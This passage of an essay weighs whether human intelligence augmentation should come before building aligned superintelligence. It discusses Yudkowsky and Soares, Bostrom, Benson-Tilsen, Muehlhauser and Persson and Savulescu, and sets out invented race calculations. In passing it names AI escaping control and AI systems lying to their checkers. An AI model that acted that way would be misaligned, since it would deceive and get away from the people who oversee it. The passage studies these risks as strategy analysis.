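The other example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Engineers now have to correct satellite clocks for its effects, so anyone who doubted the theory would soon run into trouble. Einstein worked it out decades before satellites existed, by reasoning carefully from a few faint clues. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to show that some people can find the right answer from very little evidence, although this is rare even among the best scientists.

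But Einstein could not always tell when he was right, either. In 1913 he published an earlier version of his equations for general relativity, which he abandoned two years later, and he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never succeeded. Neither mistake was disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they are asking for people more reliable than Einstein, but it means that nobody in history has shown the reliability they need.

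Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that there is no easy way to check a proposed solution. In mathematics, a computer can often confirm every step of a proof that would be much too hard for a reader to discover. They think alignment has no comparable check, which is also why they would not trust a solution written by an AI. If there were a dependable test for alignment, ordinary researchers could accept a correct design from any source, and the case for smarter people would lose most of its force.

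### What one or two steps would add

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly hope that augmentation would make researchers better at correcting themselves. Augmented researchers might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar subjects. At best, they would reach the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". They would then have to work out how to build a superintelligence from parts they understood. Companies now instead grow their systems by training and cannot explain most of what results.

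In a 2024 overview of augmentation methods, Benson-Tilsen set a target of many people with cognitive ability at least seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so this corresponds to an IQ of 205. If ability followed a bell curve even at the extremes, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen chose this level because he thinks AGI raises philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. He would not aim higher because every further change to how humans develop adds risk.

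An IQ score measures how rare a person's performance is, but it doesn't directly measure which problems they can solve. Nobody has tested anyone at seven standard deviations above the mean, let alone watched one try to align an AI. The figure of seven reflects a hope that such people would be good enough and a judgement that going much further would be reckless.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* suggested that if the problem with current researchers is overoptimism, they could correct it by changing their organisations and habits. A project could make "let's get super certain" its central rule without anyone becoming more intelligent.

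Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have done something like this. They use checklists, independent inspectors and near-miss reports because they do not expect their staff to be free of bias. Those methods grew out of real accidents, so they are better suited to an AI transition with many small failures than to one with a single large failure. They also rely on inspectors knowing what a fault looks like.

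### Could present researchers succeed if they had longer?

In 2013 Muehlhauser gave a rough estimate that was much more hopeful. He considered a possibility close to Wei Dai's, that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could align an AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unaligned one through trial and error and a lot of computing power. He doubted it, and thought people in the 130 to 170 range could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing others to build AI. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these would keep rising with IQ.

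Muehlhauser gave no calculation for these figures and described them as quick thoughts. Nobody has yet arranged for alignment researchers to work without a race, and doing so for 50 to 150 years would take a longer halt than most people think feasible. A child born at the start of such a halt could become an experienced researcher within 50 years, so there would be time both to fund today's researchers and to raise more able successors. The estimate, if correct, shows that augmentation is not strictly necessary, but it does not show that augmentation would be useless.

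One reader replied that it might be better to ask not only whether people of ordinary genius could succeed, but also how often a team that believes it has succeeded would be right, and whether the odds are better for people with IQs of 200 than 150. The reader suspected that a normal team probably could build a friendly AI, but that augmented people were more likely to do it on the first attempt without missing a vital detail.

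A team that gets better at rejecting flawed designs can make the designs it approves much more reliable, even if it gets no better at finding solutions. Suppose one in ten of the designs that researchers seriously consider would work, and that a team always recognises a good design. If the team also approves half of the flawed designs, only about 18% of the designs it approves will work. If it approves one flawed design in ten, the figure rises to 53%, and if it approves one in a hundred, to 92%.

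People who would rather improve institutions can take some hope from the same arithmetic. Two reviewers who each approve one flawed design in ten will both approve only one in a hundred, if their mistakes are independent. But a second reviewer adds almost nothing if both have the same blind spots. Alchemists, for example, had plenty of colleagues, but many of them held the same beliefs. Much of the disagreement about present researchers is about whether their mistakes about alignment are independent enough for them to catch each other's.

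Another participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* expected alignment to be only about as hard as physics or machine learning, and blamed slow progress on the field's youth and small budget. That is a reasonable starting assumption about a new science. But physicists and machine learning researchers made progress by running experiments that failed, so the comparison helps only to the extent that alignment researchers can do the same.

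### Other ways smarter people might reduce the risk

Benson-Tilsen's November 2025 essay argues more broadly that augmentation could help even if nobody ever solves alignment. He admits he started from an intuition that it is good for people to have more power to understand and change the world. He also gives weight to Yudkowsky's opinion, which is not independent evidence for readers who have already taken Yudkowsky's argument into account.

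Benson-Tilsen's most original claim is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw useful power from it. Similarly, he argues, it is much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits humanity. Because people who want good outcomes are more limited by a lack of ideas, a general increase in ideas should help them more. The missing ideas are both technical and social. For example, nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to hold off building AGI for a century.

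The surgical example supports the claim that helping is harder than hurting, but it does not show that extra intelligence will go to the harder task. If people who build AI can turn new ideas into products within months, while people trying to align it need decades, more ideas could help the builders more. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes a version of this objection, in which alignment gains most from a few extremely able people, whereas making AI more powerful also benefits from many who are only somewhat cleverer than average. If so, the form of augmentation would matter as much as the amount.

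A second channel is economic. Soares is among those who hope that enhanced people could supply much of what others want from AGI. If they did, Benson-Tilsen argues, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and companies would find it harder to justify the gamble in public. If Anyone Builds It makes the same point about rapid progress in science and medicine. Benson-Tilsen adds that a richer and healthier society would have more resources for monitoring research and negotiating treaties. It might also treat very clever children better, and he suspects that unhappy childhoods push some of them towards AI, though he has no idea whether the share is 4% or 40%.

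His evidence is the long improvement in health, leisure and freedom, which he thinks industrial wealth may have caused. But the race to build AGI is happening in the richest societies in history, and their wealth funds it. Abundance weakens the argument that humanity badly needs what AGI would provide. It has less effect on a company that wants to beat its competitors, or on a government that fears a rival will build AGI first.

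The third channel is better government. Smarter people might be better at drafting treaties that countries will sign and obey, writing regulations, and changing professional norms, all of which are hard intellectual problems. Benson-Tilsen stresses that augmentation would have to be widely available. He says that most people don't want anyone to build AGI, and that societies usually restrain dangerous minorities because majorities are stronger. Giving everyone access to augmentation would make the majority better at imposing that restraint, which a small augmented group might otherwise escape.

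He even thinks it might be good for the leaders of AI companies to be smarter. Someone who understands exponential growth well becomes alarmed at the first thousand cases of an epidemic, while others wait to see what happens. He argues that a sufficiently smart developer would likewise see that an AGI could escape control, and would stop, since almost nobody wants to die. Those who carried on would have to ignore many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than them, which would hurt morale and recruitment.

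This assumes that the warnings are correct and that very intelligent people tend to recognise this. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* found the evidence so far discouraging, because millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who is not. Ten years ago one could say that such people had never thought about the risk, but that is no longer a good excuse. People far beyond today's range of intelligence might behave differently, but this is the most relevant evidence available, and it counts against the hope that understanding the risk will be enough to stop the race.

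Benson-Tilsen has a general answer to such worries. If society tends to direct clever people into dangerous work, that is itself a serious problem, and solving it will probably take more brainpower too. However, this answer would work equally well against any objection. It shows that more intelligence would help fix the problem, but not that the fix would come before the damage.

### The reversal test

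Benson-Tilsen also offers what he jokingly calls a three-line proof. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one for avoiding disaster. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

The reasoning comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which examines whether people oppose cognitive augmentation merely because they prefer things as they are. Such a preference can be strong. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% would accept the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% wanted to keep their service, and fewer than 6% would switch.

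To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose that anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should consider decreasing it. If both changes seem bad, the person is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels are, so the person should explain why this one is. The test shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter. For example, they allow that the average size of the human heart relative to the body may well be close to ideal, because evolution would have removed worse sizes. They think this defence fails for intelligence, since evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to have children in a world without abstract work or plentiful food.

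Another possible defence is that the burden of changing would be too great. The metric system is better than American units, for example, but the United States might still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear the burden of augmentation once and enjoy the benefits permanently. They also imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that a gene therapy makes up for the loss. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Surely nobody would add more poison to prevent this, but then it is hard to see why people should refuse the same therapy if there had never been any poison.

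This is a good argument against vague unease about cleverer people, but it is weaker when applied to the risk from AI, for several reasons. The most basic reason concerns the first line of Benson-Tilsen's proof. A less intelligent humanity would be worse off in most ways, but it might build AGI later or never, which could reduce this risk. Muehlhauser leaned towards the related view that slower scientific and economic progress would improve the chances of aligned AI. Someone who thinks that risk rises steadily with intelligence is not treating the present level as ideal, so the test does not show that their view is inconsistent.

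*HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that society has adapted to people as they are. Laws, schools and political habits developed around present abilities, and some of them help to keep dangerous technology under control. A rapid change in those abilities could disrupt them, and they might adjust more slowly than the researchers they are supposed to regulate. Honesty is good, for example, but if everyone became completely truthful overnight, many of the rules that courts and businesses rely on would stop working properly until somebody rewrote them, because they were written for people who sometimes lie.

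The reply applies more to the speed of augmentation than to higher intelligence itself, since institutions could adapt given time. It still matters here, because the answer that society bears the harm only once fails if that harm is existential. In normal times, permanently smarter people would be well worth a few years of confusion, but that confusion could be fatal if AI developers were close to superintelligence at the time. Gradual augmentation during a secure halt would largely avoid the problem.

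Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is also less decisive when the proposed change is very large, because the best level is then more likely to lie between the present level and the proposed one. Creating people seven standard deviations above average would be a large change, unlike giving everyone a few extra IQ points. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the present level to meet the burden of proof.

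### What evidence would bear on the argument

Researchers can test some of these premises now by checking whether alignment methods that work on one generation of AI models keep working on much more capable ones. If the methods failed only gradually, and earlier models gave warning of each failure, the first critical attempt would look more predictable. If a method passed every test and then failed without warning in a stronger model, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

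Whether alignment researchers can judge their own ideas can also be tested. They could record how confident they are that a proposed safeguard will survive, hand it to a team that tries to break it, and count how often they were right. These records would show whether different groups make the same mistakes, and therefore how much a second reviewer would help. MIRI's history already offers some evidence, since its leaders lost hope in their main research effort without needing a disaster to convince them. That is somewhat encouraging about human judgement, although it is easier to notice that you have no solution than to find the flaw in one you believe in.

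The hardest premise to test is that people smarter than anyone alive today would fool themselves much less. Psychologists could test whether the ablest living scientists judge their own unproven ideas more accurately than other scientists judge theirs. The problems would have to be difficult for everyone, since anyone looks well calibrated on easy ones. A strong trend would be encouraging, though it might not continue beyond the range measured. Moderately augmented adults, if there ever are any, would provide better evidence. If they were no better than other researchers at predicting which of their own ideas would fail, there would be little reason to expect further augmentation to help.

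## Would smarter people have better judgement and keep humane values?

Whoever works out how to align a superintelligence will probably have a large say in its goals. Brilliant but selfish researchers would be dangerous in that position, and so would kind but reckless ones. The case for augmenting humans first therefore depends on people staying decent as they become more intelligent, and on their wisdom keeping up with their new abilities.

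### Starting with a mind that already has values

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs are not. An augmented researcher would have essentially the same brain and emotions as everyone else. If she said she wanted to save lives, other people could guess fairly well what she meant, because they have felt something similar. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but Yudkowsky and Soares think whatever drives the chatbot may have very little in common with human concern.

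Bostrom's 2014 book had already treated augmentation as one of four ways to choose a superintelligence's motives. Designers could write out the machine's goals or rules directly, though a small mistake in a definition might be catastrophic. They could give it very limited goals, such as answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. They could tell it to work out what people would want after thinking long and hard, and then to pursue that. Or they could start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, which Bostrom calls augmentation.

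Augmentation wouldn't work for a newly built AI, which has no decent motives to start from, but it could work for enhanced brains, uploaded people and even organisations. Bostrom thought the method might look more attractive as people despaired of other methods, which is roughly what happened to Yudkowsky and Soares.

Bostrom, however, was considering a human mind that becomes the superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are just intelligent enough to design one. These researchers would never have to stay sane while their own minds grew millions of times larger, so human values would have to survive a much smaller change. The researchers would still have to get those values into a machine. Starting with good people makes it more likely that those working on alignment want the right thing, but it doesn't make the technical problem any easier.

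A shared brain design doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since it produced both Florence Nightingale and Joseph Stalin. Most people also behave well partly because they need friends and colleagues, and because courts can punish them. A person who could manage without anyone's help would have fewer reasons to behave well, even with unchanged emotions. Still, nearly everybody wants humanity to survive, and that is the value that matters most if the alternative is a machine indifferent to it. The "pre-aligned" claim is therefore convincing about survival, but much less so about whether augmented people would share power fairly.

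### How values could change along the way

Bostrom's main concern was that nobody can be sure human motivation would stay intact as intelligence rose, because it is complicated, evolved and poorly understood. How likely it is to change depends on the method used to raise intelligence.

Uploading seems the most dangerous method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen rates the risk of distorted or alien values much higher for brain emulation than for the other approaches he considers. The structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence what people want and fear, are more varied than the cortex and would be harder to model accurately. Where engineers lacked knowledge, they might also try things until the emulation seemed to work. They could end up with a person who solves equations as well as the original but no longer loves her children. The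 other methods modify a normal human brain, so much less can go wrong at once.

Genetic methods have a subtler version of the problem. Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so parents who chose embryos for high test scores might unintentionally change their children's temperament. Millions of ordinary people already carry these variants, which is reassuring about each one separately, but nobody has seen what happens when one person has an extreme number of them.

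Upbringing could matter as much as biology. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists objections, not all of which he endorses, including the worry that the first parents to use augmentation would be unusually overconfident, hostile to regulation or keen to enlist their children in a cause. Other people might persecute the children, who could become bitter or reckless. Those who escaped persecution might become conceited after growing up cleverer than everyone around them.

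Augmented people might also change their values by thinking about them, and outsiders could find this the hardest change to judge. A slave owner in 1750 whose son became an abolitionist would have thought his son had lost his values, when in fact he had improved them. If augmented researchers reached moral conclusions that shocked everyone else, other people would have to decide whether those conclusions were right, and might not be able to follow the reasoning behind them.

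All these dangers grow with the size of the change. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their reassurance to "modestly smarter humans", but on the same page they hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. Benson-Tilsen's target is an IQ of about 205. That enhancement is modest compared with a superintelligence, but it goes well beyond anyone whose character has been observed. Psychologists have studied plenty of people with IQs around 145 and found them recognisably like other people, but 205 is as far above 145 as 145 is above 85. It's reasonable to expect that people at that level would still love their families and feel pity, since so much of the brain would be the same, though this is an extrapolation.

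Bostrom thought that if an AI's architecture were mathematically clean, its makers might be able to inspect its motives and even prove things about them, which nobody can do with a human being. The AI systems that companies now grow by training don't have such an architecture. For now, nobody can fully inspect either kind of mind, but people have had far more experience with human minds.

### Does intelligence bring judgement?

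Some fear that augmentation would make people more capable without making them wiser. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by Benson-Tilsen, illustrates this with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child could do terrible damage unless they also gained an adult's self-control. Augmentation could have this problem in practice because people can select only for what they can measure, and IQ tests do not measure wisdom. One reader suggested a "WQ" test, but thought it would take far too long to collect enough data to base augmentation on it.

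Writing as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. He concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks understanding makes this harder. People easily ignore a danger that seems distant and abstract, but hardly anyone jumps off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Knowledge can make an abstract danger concrete. A virus is invisible, but anyone who knows how HIV spreads will pull their arm away from a used needle. He hopes smarter people would feel the same way about unaligned AI.

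The psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied for decades how well intelligence protects people from mistakes in reasoning. In an experiment he and Richard West published in 2008, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Some were told the car was German and asked whether the United States should ban it, while others were told it was a Ford Explorer and asked whether Germany should ban it. About 78% supported banning the German car, but only about 51% supported banning the Ford. Students with high scores on the SAT, a university entrance test that correlates strongly with IQ, were as biased as those with lower scores.

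A 2012 study by West, Stanovich and a colleague is more worrying for anyone hoping smarter researchers will catch their own errors. People usually think others are more prone to bias than they are. The study found that people with higher cognitive ability were no better at avoiding this tendency, and if anything slightly worse.

Despite these results, smarter people do reason better overall. When Stanovich's group later combined many kinds of problem into one long test of rational thinking, scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. With a correlation of that size, people two standard deviations above the mean in ability (an IQ of 130) would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in rationality. But intelligence seems to help least when people judge their own side or their own minds, which alignment researchers have to do when they decide whether to trust their own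 solution.

Most of the people in these studies were students or other volunteers, and very few had an IQ near 200, so the results provide little evidence about the extremes. A correlation also doesn't show that raising someone's intelligence would raise their rationality by a matching amount. Schooling or personality might account for part of the link, and augmentation might not change either.

In 2013 Muehlhauser doubted that rationality and philosophical skill keep rising with IQ above about 140, partly because he knew too many brilliant people who would be happy with an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard something is to compress. Such an AI might fill the universe with random noise, since nothing is harder to compress. He did take it as a good sign that atheism seemed to keep increasing above 140, but a reader pointed out that the article he linked to showed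 only that the most eminent scientists are more often atheists than other scientists are. Both observations are weak evidence, and nobody seems to have a good test of philosophical skill that would settle the question.

### The people who already have high IQs

What very intelligent people do now is more direct evidence. The commenter who complained that almost none of them work on AI risk estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen objected that this assumes the whole world has the average score of its richest and healthiest countries. The commenter's revised estimates ranged from about one million to 7.5 million. Even a million would be many times the number of people working on AI risk. The commenter concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

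Benson-Tilsen answers that strategic judgement belongs with a group of rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding people very unlike oneself and helping a large group think clearly. Each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits will achieve much more with a higher IQ, while those who lack them can compensate with intelligence and good ideas, but only slowly and with a lot of effort. He concludes that augmentation would still be very valuable, and that parents and communities would also have to raise augmented children in a good environment.

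This is plausible, but it makes the number of augmented people important. Suppose one in ten thousand highly intelligent people has the missing traits. A million highly intelligent people then include a hundred who have them, and ten thousand augmented children would add only one more. That person might be extraordinary, but a project could not count on it. It would need far more children, or a way to encourage those traits too.

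A commenter on *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, who thinks that raw intelligence and good decisions about AI look "somewhat orthogonal", was tempted by the idea of choosing embryos for personality as well as intelligence. The science for this does not yet exist, and the commenter later added that even if it did, there would be no reason to expect parents to prefer careful truth-seekers to ambitious entrepreneurs. Most parents will want their children to do well, and worrying about extinction does not especially help people succeed.

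### Persson and Savulescu's warning

In a 2008 article that set off a long debate in ethics journals, Persson and Savulescu focused on the small minority of people who want to cause enormous harm, rather than on the typical augmented person. They argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Faster progress would give this minority the means to cause harm sooner, and a single success might be catastrophic. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they thought that even education and other traditional ways of improving minds might soon make it possible for one person to destroy all life on Earth.

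Simple arithmetic shows why they were not comforted by the decency of most people. If one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon, and a thousand people can make one, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%. If ten million people can make one, about ten of them would use it, and disaster is almost certain. Making everyone smarter could enormously increase the number of people who could make such a weapon, even if it made nobody crueller.

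They wanted moral enhancement, meaning a stronger sense of altruism and justice, perhaps through drugs or genetic changes, to come first or at least keep pace. If it ever became possible, they were prepared to make it compulsory. Until then, they thought faster science was on balance bad for humanity. They compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter.

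As Fenton pointed out in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), this proposal is awkward because nobody knows how to make people more altruistic by biological means, and finding out would take a great deal of science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up. Persson and Savulescu admitted this. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), also argue that the proposal would hold back the moral enhancement it calls for.

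Fenton also rejected the lottery comparison. She argued that the gains from science look small only to people who already live well, not to those who face disease or failed harvests. Refusing to enhance people is also dangerous, in her view, because humanity might need cleverer scientists, economists and politicians to deal with climate change. She went too far in saying that we would almost certainly not find a solution without enhancement, because solar power has since become much cheaper without enhanced engineers. But she was right that waiting leaves people exposed to dangers they are not yet clever enough to remove. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the main one is unaligned AI.

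The philosopher John Harris went further and held that better reasoning is largely enough to make people behave better. This is hard to reconcile with how often people know what they ought to do and don't do it.

Others doubt that moral enhancement has a definite meaning. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a reply to a later paper by the same two philosophers, Sparrow objects that the term assumes a particular, disputed view of what it means to act morally. If a drug counts as moral enhancement because it makes people behave in ways we like, then alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana might count too. A treatment that made everyone more trusting could benefit a village but do serious harm in a team checking whether an AI is lying to them.

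In the 2026 discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, one commenter, who fears "unaligned" superintelligent humans as well as unaligned machines, made a gentler proposal. They suggested that charities could pay for people's cognitive enhancement if those people also accepted a moral enhancement. The offer would be voluntary, but the commenter admitted that someone would still have to decide what counts as moral improvement. If the enhancement took place before birth, the parents would be making the choice for their child.

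Persson and Savulescu's argument is strongest against augmenting everybody while dangerous technology is advancing quickly. It is much weaker against augmenting a few hundred carefully chosen researchers, because a group that small is unlikely to include one of the rare people they fear.

### Who would hold the power?

Nobody would vote for the members of an augmented alignment team, and few people could check their work. If they succeeded, they might control the most powerful thing ever built. They could misuse it while sincerely believing that they knew what was best for everyone, and they would have better grounds for that belief than most people who have held it before.

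Very intelligent people often have little political power. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about seventy other scientists who had helped make the atomic bomb possible petitioned the American president not to use it on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. Their petition changed nothing. As the commenter on *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* observes, millions of people are smarter than the heads of governments and AI companies, but they are not in charge. This makes a takeover by geniuses less likely, but it also weakens the hope that a few thousand geniuses would lead the world to wiser decisions.

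A superintelligence would remove much of this reassurance. Szilard could not have dropped a bomb without an air force, but a team with an aligned superintelligence might not need soldiers, money or anyone's permission. The staff of an AI company that aligned a superintelligence tomorrow would pose the same danger. Augmentation makes it worse in one respect, because outsiders would understand even less of what the team was doing.

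The team could also fail even if none of its members wanted power. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of augmented people might form a close community. Its members would tend to share opinions, including mistaken ones about AI, and would be less likely to notice each other's errors. The public might trust them too much. If they all came to believe they could safely build an AGI, they might persuade everyone else to let them try.

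Benson-Tilsen would rather make augmentation available to everyone, so that the majority could restrain anyone who misused it. He also considers restricted access unfair and largely unworkable. But the technology would be expensive at first, so only a few people would have it early on, and wide access would bring back the danger that worried Persson and Savulescu. No policy on access avoids both problems. Wide access seems safer if most harm requires many people to cooperate, and restricted access seems safer if one person can cause it alone.

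In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people being augmented start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

If anyone finds a way to augment adults, it would be sensible to choose people with a record of altruism. An embryo has no such record, so a project that relied on genetic methods would have to raise the children first and choose among them later. Those it turned away would still be brilliant and free to work for somebody else. Altruism is also an imperfect guide. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, secretly passed its design to the Soviet Union out of political conviction.

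Going slowly would let people notice changes in character before they became extreme. But if each generation gained thirty IQ points, and researchers waited until its members were twenty-five before going further, getting from 100 to 205 would take four generations, or about a century. Starting with exceptionally able parents would shorten this. Taking larger steps would too, but would give less warning if something went wrong.

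Most of the safeguards would therefore have to come from the institution. It could divide the research among teams that had grown up and trained separately, making them less likely to share mistakes. It could pay people for finding flaws in designs and leave the final decision to elected officials. Governments already manage scientists whose work they do not fully understand, usually by asking other scientists. But here the only people qualified to give a second opinion might also be augmented, and officials would have to decide which of them to believe without being able to follow the argument.

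## Would smarter people bring dangerous AI sooner?

Augmented people could leave everyone worse off even if they were wise and kind. Some would work on alignment, but others would join AI companies or make discoveries in mathematics and chip design that those companies could use. If their work brought superintelligence forward by more than it did alignment, humanity would be less ready for superintelligence.

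Bostrom took up this worry in chapter 14 of his 2014 book and tentatively favoured augmentation. The answer depends on a few assumptions about what slows research down.

### What would a general speed-up change?

Bostrom starts from a principle he calls differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up the ones that protect against them. A government that followed it might fund vaccine research before funding research that makes viruses more contagious. Augmentation is hard to place under this principle because it would help both the virologists who develop vaccines and those who make viruses more contagious.

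The claim that augmentation speeds things up is empty until somebody says which things speed up more than others. Suppose a machine made everything in the world happen twice as fast, including clocks, ageing and wars. Bostrom calls this a universal accelerator. Nobody would notice the change, and history would end the same way.

He therefore imagines a lever, the "macro-structural development accelerator", that speeds up only large-scale changes in human life, such as inventions and changes of political system. The pace of daily life and the length of people's lives stay the same. Fifty thousand years ago the lever was set very low, and a thousand years could go by without one important invention, although people's days were probably as eventful as ours. Augmentation would push the lever up, so a person would live through more technological revolutions.

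Whether that is good depends on whether people mainly face state risks, which accumulate over time, or step risks, which are one-off. A soldier with his head above the parapet faces a state risk, because he is more likely to be shot the longer he stays there. A world of rival nuclear powers faces one too. Faster development helps with state risks if it leads to a safer situation. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have explored this possibility in a model of growth and existential risk. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* describes their model under the heading "Why faster may be safer".

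Going faster does not necessarily reduce a step risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. If building superintelligence is a step risk, the danger depends mostly on how well people have prepared. Bostrom thought the state risks of his time were fairly low. In his view, a catastrophe would have been very unlikely if technology had stood still for ten years, while ten more years of preparation could have made later steps much safer. He concluded that the pace of development matters mainly through its effect on preparation.

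### Does preparation take years or thought?

Some preparation takes experience. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that gives every war after its invention a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be to learn to live without war, as the countries of the European Union have done after centuries of fighting each other. That kind of learning may take generations however clever people are, in which case augmentation would mostly bring the weapon sooner.

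He thought superintelligence was a different kind of problem. Nobody can practise on one beforehand, so people have to prepare mostly by reasoning. The number of years available may then matter little in itself, compared with how much progress people have made on alignment by the time superintelligence arrives and how able they are at that moment to apply what they know and improvise the rest.

Augmentation would clearly make people more capable at the critical moment, but its effect on progress before then is less obvious. If AI arrives sooner only because people are thinking faster, they may do the same thinking about alignment in fewer years, and augmentation would neither help nor hurt that earlier progress.

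Bostrom gave two reasons to expect augmentation to be a net benefit. Extremely high ability probably matters more for alignment than for AI development, because AI developers can make up for a lack of insight through trial and error. Smarter people and societies should also recognize sooner that alignment needs attention. He concluded that augmentation looks desirable, at least for dealing with dangers that call for foresight and abstract reasoning.

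He was right that trial and error would drive AI development, but less right about alignment, because much of that research now also consists of experiments on existing models. If those experiments are useful, some of the preparation has to wait for suitable models to study. The small number of very clever people now working on alignment also counts against his second reason.

### Two invented races

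The simple calculation below uses invented figures to show how much depends on waiting. In it, "years of thought" means work that would take half as long if everybody thought twice as fast.

In the slow-tests race, aligning AI takes 15 years of thought plus ten years of watching how AI systems behave, which nobody can speed up. Building dangerous AI takes 30 years of thought. In the slow-chips race, aligning AI takes 35 years of thought, while building dangerous AI takes ten years of thought plus 20 years of waiting for chip factories and power stations.

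| Race | Alignment ready after | Dangerous AI after | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tests, present speed | 10 + 15 = 25 years | 30 years | Alignment, by 5 years |
| Slow tests, thought doubled | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 years | 15 years | Dangerous AI, by 2.5 years |
| Slow chips, present speed | 35 years | 20 + 10 = 30 years | Dangerous AI, by 5 years |
| Slow chips, thought doubled | 17.5 years | 20 + 5 = 25 years | Alignment, by 7.5 years |

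The same augmentation turns a safe world into a doomed one in the slow-tests race and does the opposite in the slow-chips race. If thinking speeds up by a factor s, the thinking times shrink and the waiting times stay as they are:

alignment's lead = (AI's waiting − alignment's waiting) + (AI's thinking − alignment's thinking) ÷ s

As s grows, the part of the lead that comes from thinking shrinks towards zero, so when people on both sides are very clever, the side with less waiting to do wins. A speed-up of only 50% is enough to produce a tie in the slow-tests race, and 25% is enough in the slow-chips race.

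Some people expect safety to come more from governments, through regulation or a halt, than from alignment research. Passing laws and negotiating treaties is mostly waiting, which faster thinking would not shorten. If governments need 25 years to agree on a halt, and dangerous AI is 30 years of thought away, doubling the speed of thought would bring dangerous AI in 15 years, ten years before the halt. This is a good reason to want the halt before the augmentation, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

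### Would faster growth be a good model?

Before Bostrom's book came out, people at MIRI argued about a similar question in economics. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is short for friendly AI) asked whether a poorer world might be safer. He thought alignment was most likely to fail for lack of serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. Twenty people can search a forest much faster than one person can, but they can't understand a detective novel any faster by reading a chapter each. He expected alignment to be more like the novel, while builders of unfriendly AI could combine many pieces developed in parallel and use computing power in place of understanding.

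Growth would therefore help unfriendly AI more than alignment research. Yudkowsky said he would rather have unfriendly AI due in 2055 than in 2035. He did not recommend slowing the economy, because anything he or his readers could do would have a tiny effect and might be risky. He also doubted that growth would help by bringing augmentation sooner, because it would speed up AI too. Augmented people might then arrive with less alignment research already done and less time left to work.

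A few months later Muehlhauser applied the argument to augmentation. He thought any powerful method would probably spread widely and speed up science and the economy, and he regarded this as one of the two most important considerations. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that worlds with slower progress do better. His feelings did not yet match this view, and he remembered greeting some economic news with glee before realising that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

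Katja Grace thought Yudkowsky had the effect backwards. She argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that unless the population also grows, a richer economy means each person gets more done in a lifetime. Driverless cars and better coffee lids, for example, give researchers more time to think. Researchers can then take a line of thought further before they retire and somebody else has to start again from ignorance. Growth should therefore help subjects that depend on long chains of reasoning.

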